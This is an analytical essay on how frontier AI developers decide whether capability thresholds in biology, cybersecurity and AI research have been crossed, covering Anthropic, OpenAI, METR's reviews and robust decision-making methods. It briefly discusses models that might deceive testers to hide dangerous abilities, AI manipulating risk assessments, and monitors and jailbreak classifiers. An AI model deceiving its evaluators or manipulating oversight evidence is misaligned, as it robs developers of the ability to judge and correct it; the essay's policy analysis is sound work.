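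Google DeepMind and Anthropic come closer to a rule-out trigger for models that might work against their developers. Google DeepMind acts when it "cannot rule out" that a model could significantly undermine human control. Anthropic's sabotage threshold requires only that serious sabotage be plausible. One likely reason is that a model able to deceive its testers could hide the evidence that a rule-in trigger requires. The initial response is also a fairly small burden, since both companies begin by assessing the risk and add restrictions if they find it too high.

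OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached "Critical", its higher threshold, but Astra reached that level in cybersecurity while the 2025 version was still in use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making structured safety documentation a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards. That would put the burden of proof on the developer during training, well before release. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

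### Two decisions about biology

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its rule-out trigger to Claude Opus 4 and activated safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which combine limits on misuse with better protection of the model weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's previous best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed these safeguards. Anthropic began preparing them anyway because it expected its next models to be more likely to reach the threshold.

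The evidence was a trend and the fact that Anthropic could no longer make a convincing case that the risk from Opus 4 was low. It had no proof that the model was dangerous. For the earlier model, as METR describes, Anthropic had run trials with novices, tested whether the model could automate steps in acquiring a pathogen, and used a public biology benchmark. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time as Opus 4 but under the lighter ASL-2 standard, which is limited evidence that the rule can distinguish between models.

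Under ASL-3, Anthropic uses classifiers to block dangerous exchanges as they happen and stronger classifiers to search for jailbreaks afterwards. Some users get access without the blocks. Crouse (2025) reports in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that the company also limited outbound traffic to protect the weights, which makes it harder for a thief to copy a whole model.

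OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Months earlier, it had described its deep research system as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. By June it had set out plans for stronger safeguards as its models approached that threshold, which it calls High. It then treated ChatGPT agent as High, although it said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could give novices this help.

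Under a strict rule-in trigger, OpenAI could have waited for the danger to be confirmed before adding safeguards. A staff member quoted in Fortune (2025) could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards. Those included refusals and systems that flag suspicious requests for expert review. The next month, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way and explained the decision in almost the same words.

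Outside reactions were mixed. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. A critic complained in *ChatGPT Agent* that OpenAI did not say whether it had met its own High standard for security. The critic added that the standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim that OpenAI had met it.

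The threshold is vague too. Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that the threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to make a weapon, or all of them. No trial can show that a model is below a threshold that could mean either.

The novice laboratory trial, which used several models from that period, later suggested that both companies may have acted on false alarms, at least about the risk from beginners. But the trial was too small to settle the question, and Anthropic was still unsure more than nine months after activating ASL-3.

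Early action on weak evidence looked better in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined from preliminary evidence that Astra might have Critical abilities, and added monitoring whenever the model used tools. After more evaluations, it concluded on 1 September, 25 days later, that the model did meet the threshold. A computer can quickly confirm that an attack worked, while a biology trial needs people, laboratory time and living cells. A rule-out trigger in biology may therefore have to operate for much longer before anyone learns whether it was right.

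### What the safeguards cost

Filters like those used in 2025 require computing power and staff time. They also block some harmless questions from scientists, which is presumably one reason Anthropic exempts some users.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a related safeguard, the company's new monitoring of models that use tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI reports that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it, because the figure applies only to running monitored models. A biology filter has a narrower job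 and may cost less.

The disruption after the breach was probably a larger burden. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. In mid-August, a significant number of other workloads were still waiting for more secure systems.

A company can also make a safeguard easier to implement by narrowing the threats it must stop. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced ASL-3 protections for Opus 4, Anthropic changed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic argued that theft by the few employees capable of it would add little danger, since the main worry was a jailbreak that many people could use. That argument is plausible for weapons that novices might make, but the timing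 makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether Anthropic corrected the standard or adjusted it to what the company could achieve.

### Known weapons and new ones

By late 2026, each of the three companies had two levels of concern in biology. Anthropic and OpenAI separated them mainly by whether the weapon was new, while Google DeepMind separated them by how much harm would follow.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
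|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to make a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 |
| OpenAI | Meaningfully help novices make known threats | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
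| Google DeepMind | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks with significant harm | Help the same people enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |

Anthropic rewrote its higher threshold in May 2026. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help expert teams. Under the current version, it must be able to do the work of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, for a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a company can't lower its estimate of a model's help by pointing to rival models.

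The new wording is more precise, and it states what a model would have to replace. It may also be harder to meet, since a model could save an expert team years of work without replacing its best specialist.

The two views disagree much more about new weapons than about known ones. On the pattern-matching view, known weapons are the more immediate worry, because a model can repeat what scientists have written about them but should fail to design a new one. On the reasoning view, a model that can solve open problems in mathematics might also solve them in biology, although no computer program can check each step in biology. Separate thresholds for known and new weapons therefore let the two sides agree on safeguards for known weapons while they continue to argue about new ones.

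Anthropic's recent decisions follow the same approach. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached the threshold for known weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for new weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in his review of the release, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance.

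He doubts the margin, because an alert works only if a model passes through the warning range and somebody tests it there. If one generation of models is safely below the range and the next is above the threshold, the alert gives no advance warning. On one cyber test, AISI's Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went from always failing to always succeeding in a single generation. One test doesn't show that biology capabilities will change as abruptly, and laboratory work may slow any change down. But a margin based on past progress gives little protection against a jump larger than any seen before.

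Anthropic could reduce this risk by acting as soon as it cannot rule out that a model has reached the higher threshold. Its planned response at that threshold is mainly to extend existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers on specific threats, which is much less disruptive than a pause. However, the extra filters would burden working biologists more, because the questions that would help an expert make a new pathogen overlap with those asked in ordinary advanced research.

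### When the trigger never switches off

As models improve, it becomes harder to show that they lack a dangerous ability, so rule-out triggers switch safeguards on and keep them on. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent and then GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence, and Anthropic now plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections indefinitely. A trigger that is always on no longer helps governments or the public identify which model to worry about, and someone with the pattern-matching view would see it as a permanent false alarm.

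The drawback is smaller than it sounds for weaker models. Anthropic's rule applied to Opus 4 but not to Sonnet 4, and a few weeks after its decision on ChatGPT agent, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High. The trigger applies mainly to each company's best models, which are also the ones people disagree about most.

When a model's danger cannot be ruled out, a false alarm is tolerable if the safeguard imposes little burden. If a filter uses a modest share of computing and blocks few legitimate questions, a sceptic can accept it without accepting that the model is dangerous. Disputes about whether the model ever crossed the threshold then matter less, because the product remains available either way. This argument is convincing for biology filters on a model that runs on the company's own computers, provided that the filters work and a determined attacker cannot easily bypass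 them.

Filters offer little protection for open-weight models, because users can easily remove them. A developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability therefore has no practical safeguard for an open release and must keep the weights private.

It also fails when the prescribed response is drastic. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development when a model reaches Critical, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. If doubt alone required that halt, and lasted as long as it has in biology, development could stop for a year or more over an ability the model never had. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because it expected to face this kind of doubt.

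With Astra, OpenAI added monitoring, moved work to more secure systems and held back its largest training run while the evidence was still preliminary, but it continued smaller-scale training. A policy could make such steps explicit by requiring less burdensome safeguards as soon as a company can't rule out the capability, and more burdensome ones as the evidence grows.

Some costly safeguards, especially security against state-backed hackers, take years to build, so a company that waits for strong evidence before starting will finish too late. It can begin preparing under the weaker standard of evidence even if it doesn't impose restrictions under that standard. Anthropic did this on a smaller scale in 2025, when it started work on ASL-3 before it had a model that needed it.

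## What happened when a developer could not tell whether its AI research threshold had been crossed?

A developer can leave a biology filter on for as long as the doubt lasts, because the filter is a small burden. Doubt about AI research ability is harder to manage, because a model that speeds up AI research also shortens the time until models reach every other threshold. Anthropic says it focuses on AI research rather than other fields partly for this reason. It also thinks AI research suits current models and is easier to assess.

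In 2026 Anthropic judged three times whether it had crossed its threshold for AI research. It answered no in February, not quite in August and yes in November. Outsiders could not fully check any of these answers, and METR, which saw much of the private evidence, was unsure about the last two.

### A survey of 16 people

In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the lower level. It conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

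Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February used this finding to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low, because a model that can't easily do an entry-level researcher's job can't automate research as a whole. An inability argument like this needs evidence of the model failing at something. But Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

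The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding. Five of the 16 participants did not initially choose the lowest answer. Anthropic messaged those five directly and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

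The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported a unanimous result even though, by their estimate, two in five such models would cross the threshold.

METR raised this problem and several others in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The survey opened with a statement to staff that it was a main input for ruling the next safety level in or out, and the label above the crucial question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Either could have nudged people towards a reassuring answer, as could following up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw summaries of those follow-up exchanges, though, and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. METR also doubted, because of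 its earlier trials with programmers, that people can judge how much AI affects their own work.

In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) added that one of the five respondents had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

METR was also uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low, because progress could speed up enormously without any model replacing a whole research team. This could happen if models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

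Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating an important field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic without this outside evidence. METR published its review in May, so some of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model in February and could not have justified the release.

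The review was not fully independent, because Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic did not use that right and removed nothing from the review. METR wants future agreements to let a company redact sensitive information but not block publication.

### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic changed the threshold twice more in the following months. The table shows how its two parts developed.

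| Policy version | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Fully automate entry-level AI research work | Fit two years of average 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Fully automate research in key fields | Much the same, but readers could take it to mean doubling researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | See or expect twice the rate of progress possible without significant AI help, plausibly because of automation |

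Under version 3.4, the threshold can be met by a model replacing the staff or by faster progress overall. To meet it the second way, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be twice the fastest pace the company has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

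Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power grows threefold in a normal year and better methods make each unit of it three times as effective, for a combined gain of 9. Two such years would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so a company whose pace had doubled would gain 81-fold in a single year. If G is the normal yearly gain and H is the new one, the acceleration is

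a = log H / log G

and Anthropic meets this part of the threshold when a reaches 2. A gain of 18, which sounds like a doubling, gives an acceleration of only 1.3.

If computing power in this example still grows only threefold, research would have to produce methods that supply the remaining 27-fold gain, up from threefold before. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, methods would have to improve at three times the old pace.

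Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to speed up discoveries by a factor of 2 to 3. She is at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so if only their work gets faster, discoveries speed up by less than the work does. In her simple model, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and without extra computing power the labour must increase by the square of the speed-up, or about 4 to 9 times. The requirement also rises over time because the easiest discoveries are made first. She estimates that it is perhaps 10 times by now, but calls the figure very uncertain.

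Doubling researchers' productivity would therefore fall far short of doubling progress, and Anthropic had clarified in April that its threshold concerned progress. Kwa (2026), also at METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concludes that if the code is as good as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. Even if he is right, a doubling of output would not show that Anthropic had reached the threshold.

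The new wording helps people who disagree about capability, because they can try to measure the pace of progress without first agreeing on whether models reason. It also sets different standards of proof for the pace and its cause. Anthropic has to determine that progress has doubled or soon will, which is a rule-in trigger, but only has to find it plausible that automation is responsible.

### An acceleration of 1.97

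The public version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. The technology news site SiliconANGLE quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than before. Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models had been a key factor in keeping progress fast since then.

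In the private version, which was less reassuring, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR read the private version and published its review on 5 November. It calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative to the public than "less than 2". METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed what it calls an early warning threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

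In Anthropic's example, an acceleration of 1.97 would mean a yearly gain of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold. No existing measure of AI capability is precise enough to distinguish the two. The public statement was probably true as a central estimate, but readers could easily have assumed there was a comfortable margin.

When an estimate is this close to the threshold, the burden of proof determines when the developer must respond. If the policy had required a response unless Anthropic could rule out a crossing, Anthropic would have had to respond in August, because it could not show that the acceleration was below 2. Under its actual policy, it could wait until it determined that the threshold had been met, which it did in November. At twice the old pace, the nearly four months between 15 July and that determination would contain almost eight months of ordinary progress.

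Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review of the August report but had not done so. METR reviewed the report's section on AI research as part of a separate investigation.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

That investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR supplied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed around 15 employees. They also studied internal data on staffing, computing power and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, but did not try those models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

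METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The table gives its estimates of how fast capabilities have improved since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same models under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
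| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or from assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions varies. METR found that most alternative assumptions about difficulty fitted the data about equally well. Not everyone on the METR team agreed with the overall judgement.

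Unreleased models made a large difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could see one jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. Including the internal models makes a lasting acceleration more likely and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A forecaster or regulator who follows only product launches would have missed this evidence.

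METR offers two explanations for why the figure across all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone is presumably the better guide. A relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the change, which matters for the threshold because the policy requires a comparison with the company's fastest sustained pace, not just its most recent one.

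The two views of capability lead to different readings of the same estimates. On the pattern-matching view, faster progress on a benchmark index may mostly reflect more training on similar tasks, and METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. On the reasoning view, the gains should also carry over to the open-ended parts of research, which would speed up progress further. Measuring how fast models improve instead of what a model can do therefore avoids only part of the disagreement.

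### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. This was a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the question.

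In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, the average respondent reported working about 12 times faster with Anthropic's best internal model. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to her own estimate of 10. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and February's survey had already shown that staff judgements can be fragile.

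People who accept METR's numbers could still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. If progress were twice as fast as before and AI were responsible for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one, so AI would have multiplied the pace by only about 1.7. This is not a doubling on a strict reading of the policy, which compares progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions. Cotra instead compares the current pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The policy requires both comparisons, but METR's public figures don't establish either one precisely.

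Readers can't settle the matter from the published evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to indicate where a redaction mattered, but it said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

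Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, who cites the Associated Press, McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. That reason is plausible, but it would also apply to almost any good evidence about this threshold, because the evidence that convinces an evaluator that research has sped up often describes how it did.

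*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how thorough it was.

### Meeting a threshold in advance

Anthropic announced its verdict to investors. On 26 October it had filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must submit before it sells shares to the US public. Zinner compares three versions of one paragraph on the risks of faster AI development:

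- **26 October:** Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- **2 November:** It added that this had already happened in the past. It also said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold.
- **10 November:** It said it had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It had not based the determination on what it had observed from current models.

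The third version also dropped a sentence stating that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

A day before the third version, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's research staff. The system card is compatible with the filing, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the company's overall pace. But the new threshold is awkward for safety cases, which usually cover a particular system. A rate of progress belongs to a series of models and to the company that builds them, so Anthropic can meet the threshold without being able to name a model that crossed it.

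Anthropic has a good reason for acting on expectations. As it notes in the filing, much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. Researchers have to make a discovery, train a model with it and test the model before the benchmark trend changes. Averaging adds a further delay. Suppose progress suddenly doubles in speed, and an analyst compares the past twelve months with the old pace. After m months, the measured acceleration is

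1 + m/12

so the analyst will see 1.25 after three months and 1.5 after six, and will not see the full doubling for a year. A rule that waited for this measurement would respond to research that the company had finished long before.

Forecasts avoid the delay but are harder to check. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected from them and when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't communicate because of the redactions, so the public can't see the kind of evidence Anthropic based its determination on.

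Anthropic also decides for itself when a forecast is strong enough, and the executives who make that judgement face different pressures in different documents. If a risk report finds that the company has met a threshold, the company faces new work and public criticism. In a share offering, leaving out a known risk can lead to lawsuits, while claiming rapid progress may attract investors. These pressures may help explain why the determination first appeared in a filing, but there is no direct evidence that they affected it, and the underlying data had also changed since August.

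The people who check such judgements increasingly depend on AI as well. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment risk assessment, and Kwa says that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI research is highly automated, models may produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate it. It recommends that developers then treat much of the key evidence as possibly suspect. If Anthropic has met the threshold, this warning applies to the evidence for its next decision.

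### A six-week delay

The determination did not by itself oblige Anthropic to pause, because the company had dropped its general promise to do so in February.

At this threshold, Anthropic instead plans to keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of how its models behave, and internal testing that finds more jailbreaks than all the participants in its public bug-bounty programmes combined. It will publish the results in Risk Reports, which at least one disinterested outside expert will review. In the 10 November filing, it said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

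Twenty days later, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. It said that no incident had prompted the delay. In the essay announcing it, Amodei wrote that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain". He proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without much human help. Such limits would depend on measuring the same acceleration that Anthropic and METR had struggled to quantify.

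Delaying the next model's pretraining may do little to slow research at Anthropic, because the company is continuing its smaller-scale work. The threshold concerns how fast researchers can work with the help of AI, and they still have the existing models. Anthropic is addressing this more directly with an experiment in which it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

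## What does robust decision-making add, and how do the three approaches compare?

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and still could not say for certain whether the company had crossed its threshold for AI research. Robust decision-making is a family of methods for making decisions under that kind of uncertainty. Developers can use it to find policies that do acceptably well across many possible futures, instead of best in the most likely one, so they can act before people agree on which future is most likely. Researchers at RAND began developing the approach in the early 1990s for problems such as climate change and eastern Europe's transition to market economies.

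### Deciding without agreed probabilities

Robust decision-making is meant for deep uncertainty, which *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes as a situation where analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely its possible states are, or how to value the outcomes. Any one of these is enough, and the dispute about AI capability involves all three. The pattern-matching view and the reasoning view are rival accounts of how a model produces a test score, and they lead to different probabilities that the model is dangerous. People also disagree about values, since a biologist whose questions are blocked by a filter will weigh false alarms more heavily than someone who fears an engineered pandemic.

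A conventional analysis takes the best available estimate and picks the policy with the best expected result. Robust decision-making works in the other direction, from policies to the assumptions that would make them fail:

1. List the policies, the uncertain facts, the ways of measuring success, and the relationships that connect them.
2. Use a computer to run every policy through a large number of futures, from hundreds to millions. A future here is a set of assumptions about the uncertain facts, and it does not need a probability.
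3. Search for the futures in which each policy does badly, and work out what they have in common.
4. Revise the policies to deal with those futures, and run them again.

Lempert (2019) calls this stress-testing in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*. The people responsible still have to choose, but they know in which futures their choice would turn out badly.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes tried the method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century, with RAND experts standing in for people on different sides of the debate. No fixed strategy was robust, whether it stayed the course, sped up slightly or began a crash effort. The researchers then tried strategies with near-term milestones, searched for the future in which a promising one did worst, and added a "safety valve" to make sure emissions fall without the cost climbing too high (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005, *Shaping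 the Future*). A second search found a worst case for the revised strategy too, but the researchers could describe it and ask how likely it would have to be before another strategy was better.

Regulators have also tried the method. *Managing Water Quality in the Face of Uncertainty* (2015) covers two pilot studies for the US Environmental Protection Agency, on the Patuxent River in Maryland and a tributary of the Illinois River. Both clean-up plans met their targets under current assumptions, so an agency that checked only its best estimate would have approved them. But both missed their targets in many futures with a different climate or other changes. Modified plans, and plans that managers could adjust later, often did better.

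Analysts often compare policies by their regret, which is the difference between a policy's loss in a given state of the world and the loss of the best policy for that state. If L(a, s) is the loss from policy a in state s, then

R(a, s) = L(a, s) − the smallest loss that any policy on the list achieves in s

Regret counts only the loss that a better policy would have avoided. If a model turns out to be dangerous, even the best policy will lead to some loss, and regret leaves that part out. Lempert and colleagues call a strategy robust if its regret is small over a wide range of futures and for people with different values. One common rule, which the statistician L. J. Savage described around 1950, is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

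### Plans that change on a signal

Robust policies are often adaptive, because a plan that can change relies on fewer predictions being correct. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013) proposes that planners commit to some actions now and set up a framework to guide later ones. The approach comes from Dutch water management, where engineers had to revise their plans each time new climate scenarios came out.

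The planner first works out under what conditions each action will stop meeting its goal. One flood defence might protect against a metre of sea-level rise and another against two. People don't have to agree on when the sea will rise by a metre, only that the first defence will no longer be enough when it does. The planner then maps the possible sequences of actions, rules out those that would block a useful later step, and chooses signposts, which are things to monitor for a warning that the next step is due. The warning has to come early enough to build the next defence in time.

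An if-then commitment resembles a single step in such a plan. A pathway also covers earlier preparation and what to do if the response fails. An AI developer might begin with a filter on biology questions, start work on stronger measures when a red team can get past the filter in less than a month, and stop relying on the filter alone once a red team can do so in a day. People who disagree about whether models reason can still agree on how long the red team took.

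Floods and other extreme events are too rare to reveal a trend in time, so a plan to prevent them has to track something else as its signpost. AI misuse has the same problem, since years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about a small annual risk. Anthropic's trouble with lagging indicators shows that even a measure of steady progress can reveal a change late. A useful signpost therefore has to change well before the harm occurs, which usually makes its connection to the harm more debatable.

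### A lake with an unknown threshold

*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) is the study closest to the problem of capability thresholds. It is about an imaginary town that wants economic development, which will pollute its lake with phosphorus. Past some level of pollution, the lake suddenly turns cloudy and may never recover. The townspeople disagree about what that level is.

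ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), an exercise from a university course, rebuilds the model and gives its main equation. If X is the concentration of phosphorus this year and P is the pollution the town adds, then next year's concentration is on average

0.2X + 0.1 + P

with a further 0.25 if X has reached the threshold, because a cloudy lake recycles phosphorus that it would otherwise lose. This extra term can make the damage permanent. If the town stops polluting altogether, a clear lake settles at a concentration of 0.125 but a cloudy one settles at about 0.44. So if the threshold is 0.3, a lake that has turned cloudy stays cloudy whatever the town does.

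In the exercise, evidence from nearby lakes suggests that the threshold is about 0.8, though it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. The town chooses how much pollution to allow at first, how fast to let it grow, and how wide a safety margin to keep. If the town trusts its estimate, its best strategy starts with pollution of 0.31. If the threshold is actually 0.3, an average first year is enough to cross it. A cautious strategy starts at 0.01 and keeps about twice the safety margin. The table shows the value of each strategy to the town over 100 years, with later years counting for less.

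| True threshold | Strategy that trusts the estimate | Cautious strategy | Regret of the worse choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| 0.3 | −310.8 | −17.4 | 293.4 |

The town loses 8 if it is too cautious and 293 if it is too bold. If these were the only two possibilities, the town would need to be about 97% sure of the higher threshold (odds of 37 to 1) before the bolder strategy made sense. The course's instructor could not fully reproduce the original results and read the cautious strategy's settings off a graph, so the exact odds matter less than the large gap between the two losses.

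Lempert and Collins compared a strategy that maximises expected value with the precautionary principle and three versions of robustness. The first version gives up some performance under the best estimate to depend less on that estimate. The second aims for results that are good enough in as many futures as possible, and the third keeps options open. Similar strategies were the most robust under all three versions. Lempert and Collins concluded that robust strategies may be preferable to optimal ones when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options to choose from.

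Earlier work had cast doubt on the optimal strategy. *The Lake Problem*, an online guide to the model, credits Peterson, Carpenter and Brock with showing in 2003 that people who maximise expected value can make the lake collapse repeatedly when they are unsure of the threshold. Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, describes a real case in which scientists trying to save the Sumatran rhino ranked their options by expected value, and captive breeding came first. Policymakers adopted it, with disastrous results. The plan was especially vulnerable to accidents in the captive population, so a modest underestimate of that risk could change the ranking. The case shows how much can depend on a probability that experts guessed, although a single bad outcome can't prove that the decision was unwise.

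Sprenger is equally critical of precaution as a rule for making decisions. One version of the rule requires people to choose whichever action is less likely to end in disaster, even if accepting a tiny extra chance of disaster would bring a much larger chance of a good result. Nobody could approve a new medicine under that rule. Sprenger argues that a precautionary decision is better understood as one that holds up when the model behind it changes. Lempert and Collins similarly conclude that robust methods capture the spirit of the precautionary principle while avoiding some of its faults.

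The comparison with AI is imperfect. The town controls all the pollution, whereas one developer controls only its own models. The town also learns more about the threshold as it approaches, but AI developers have come close to a threshold in biology without learning much about it. If warnings are that poor, an AI developer has more reason than the town to keep a wide margin.

### What researchers have applied to AI

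Work applying these ideas to advanced AI consists mostly of proposals. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends robust decision-making because policies built on contested forecasts tend to fail. Either the parties can't agree on the assumptions and do nothing, or they trust a forecast that turns out to be wrong. Mengesha finds that developers' policies have clear internal triggers but contain little on how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would coordinate their response if prevention failed.

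The proposed remedy is a public registry. An independent panel would write scenarios, and each organisation would file a plan that sets out what would trigger action, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Organisations might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The bond is the most useful part for people who doubt a developer's promises, because it gives the developer a financial reason to keep them.

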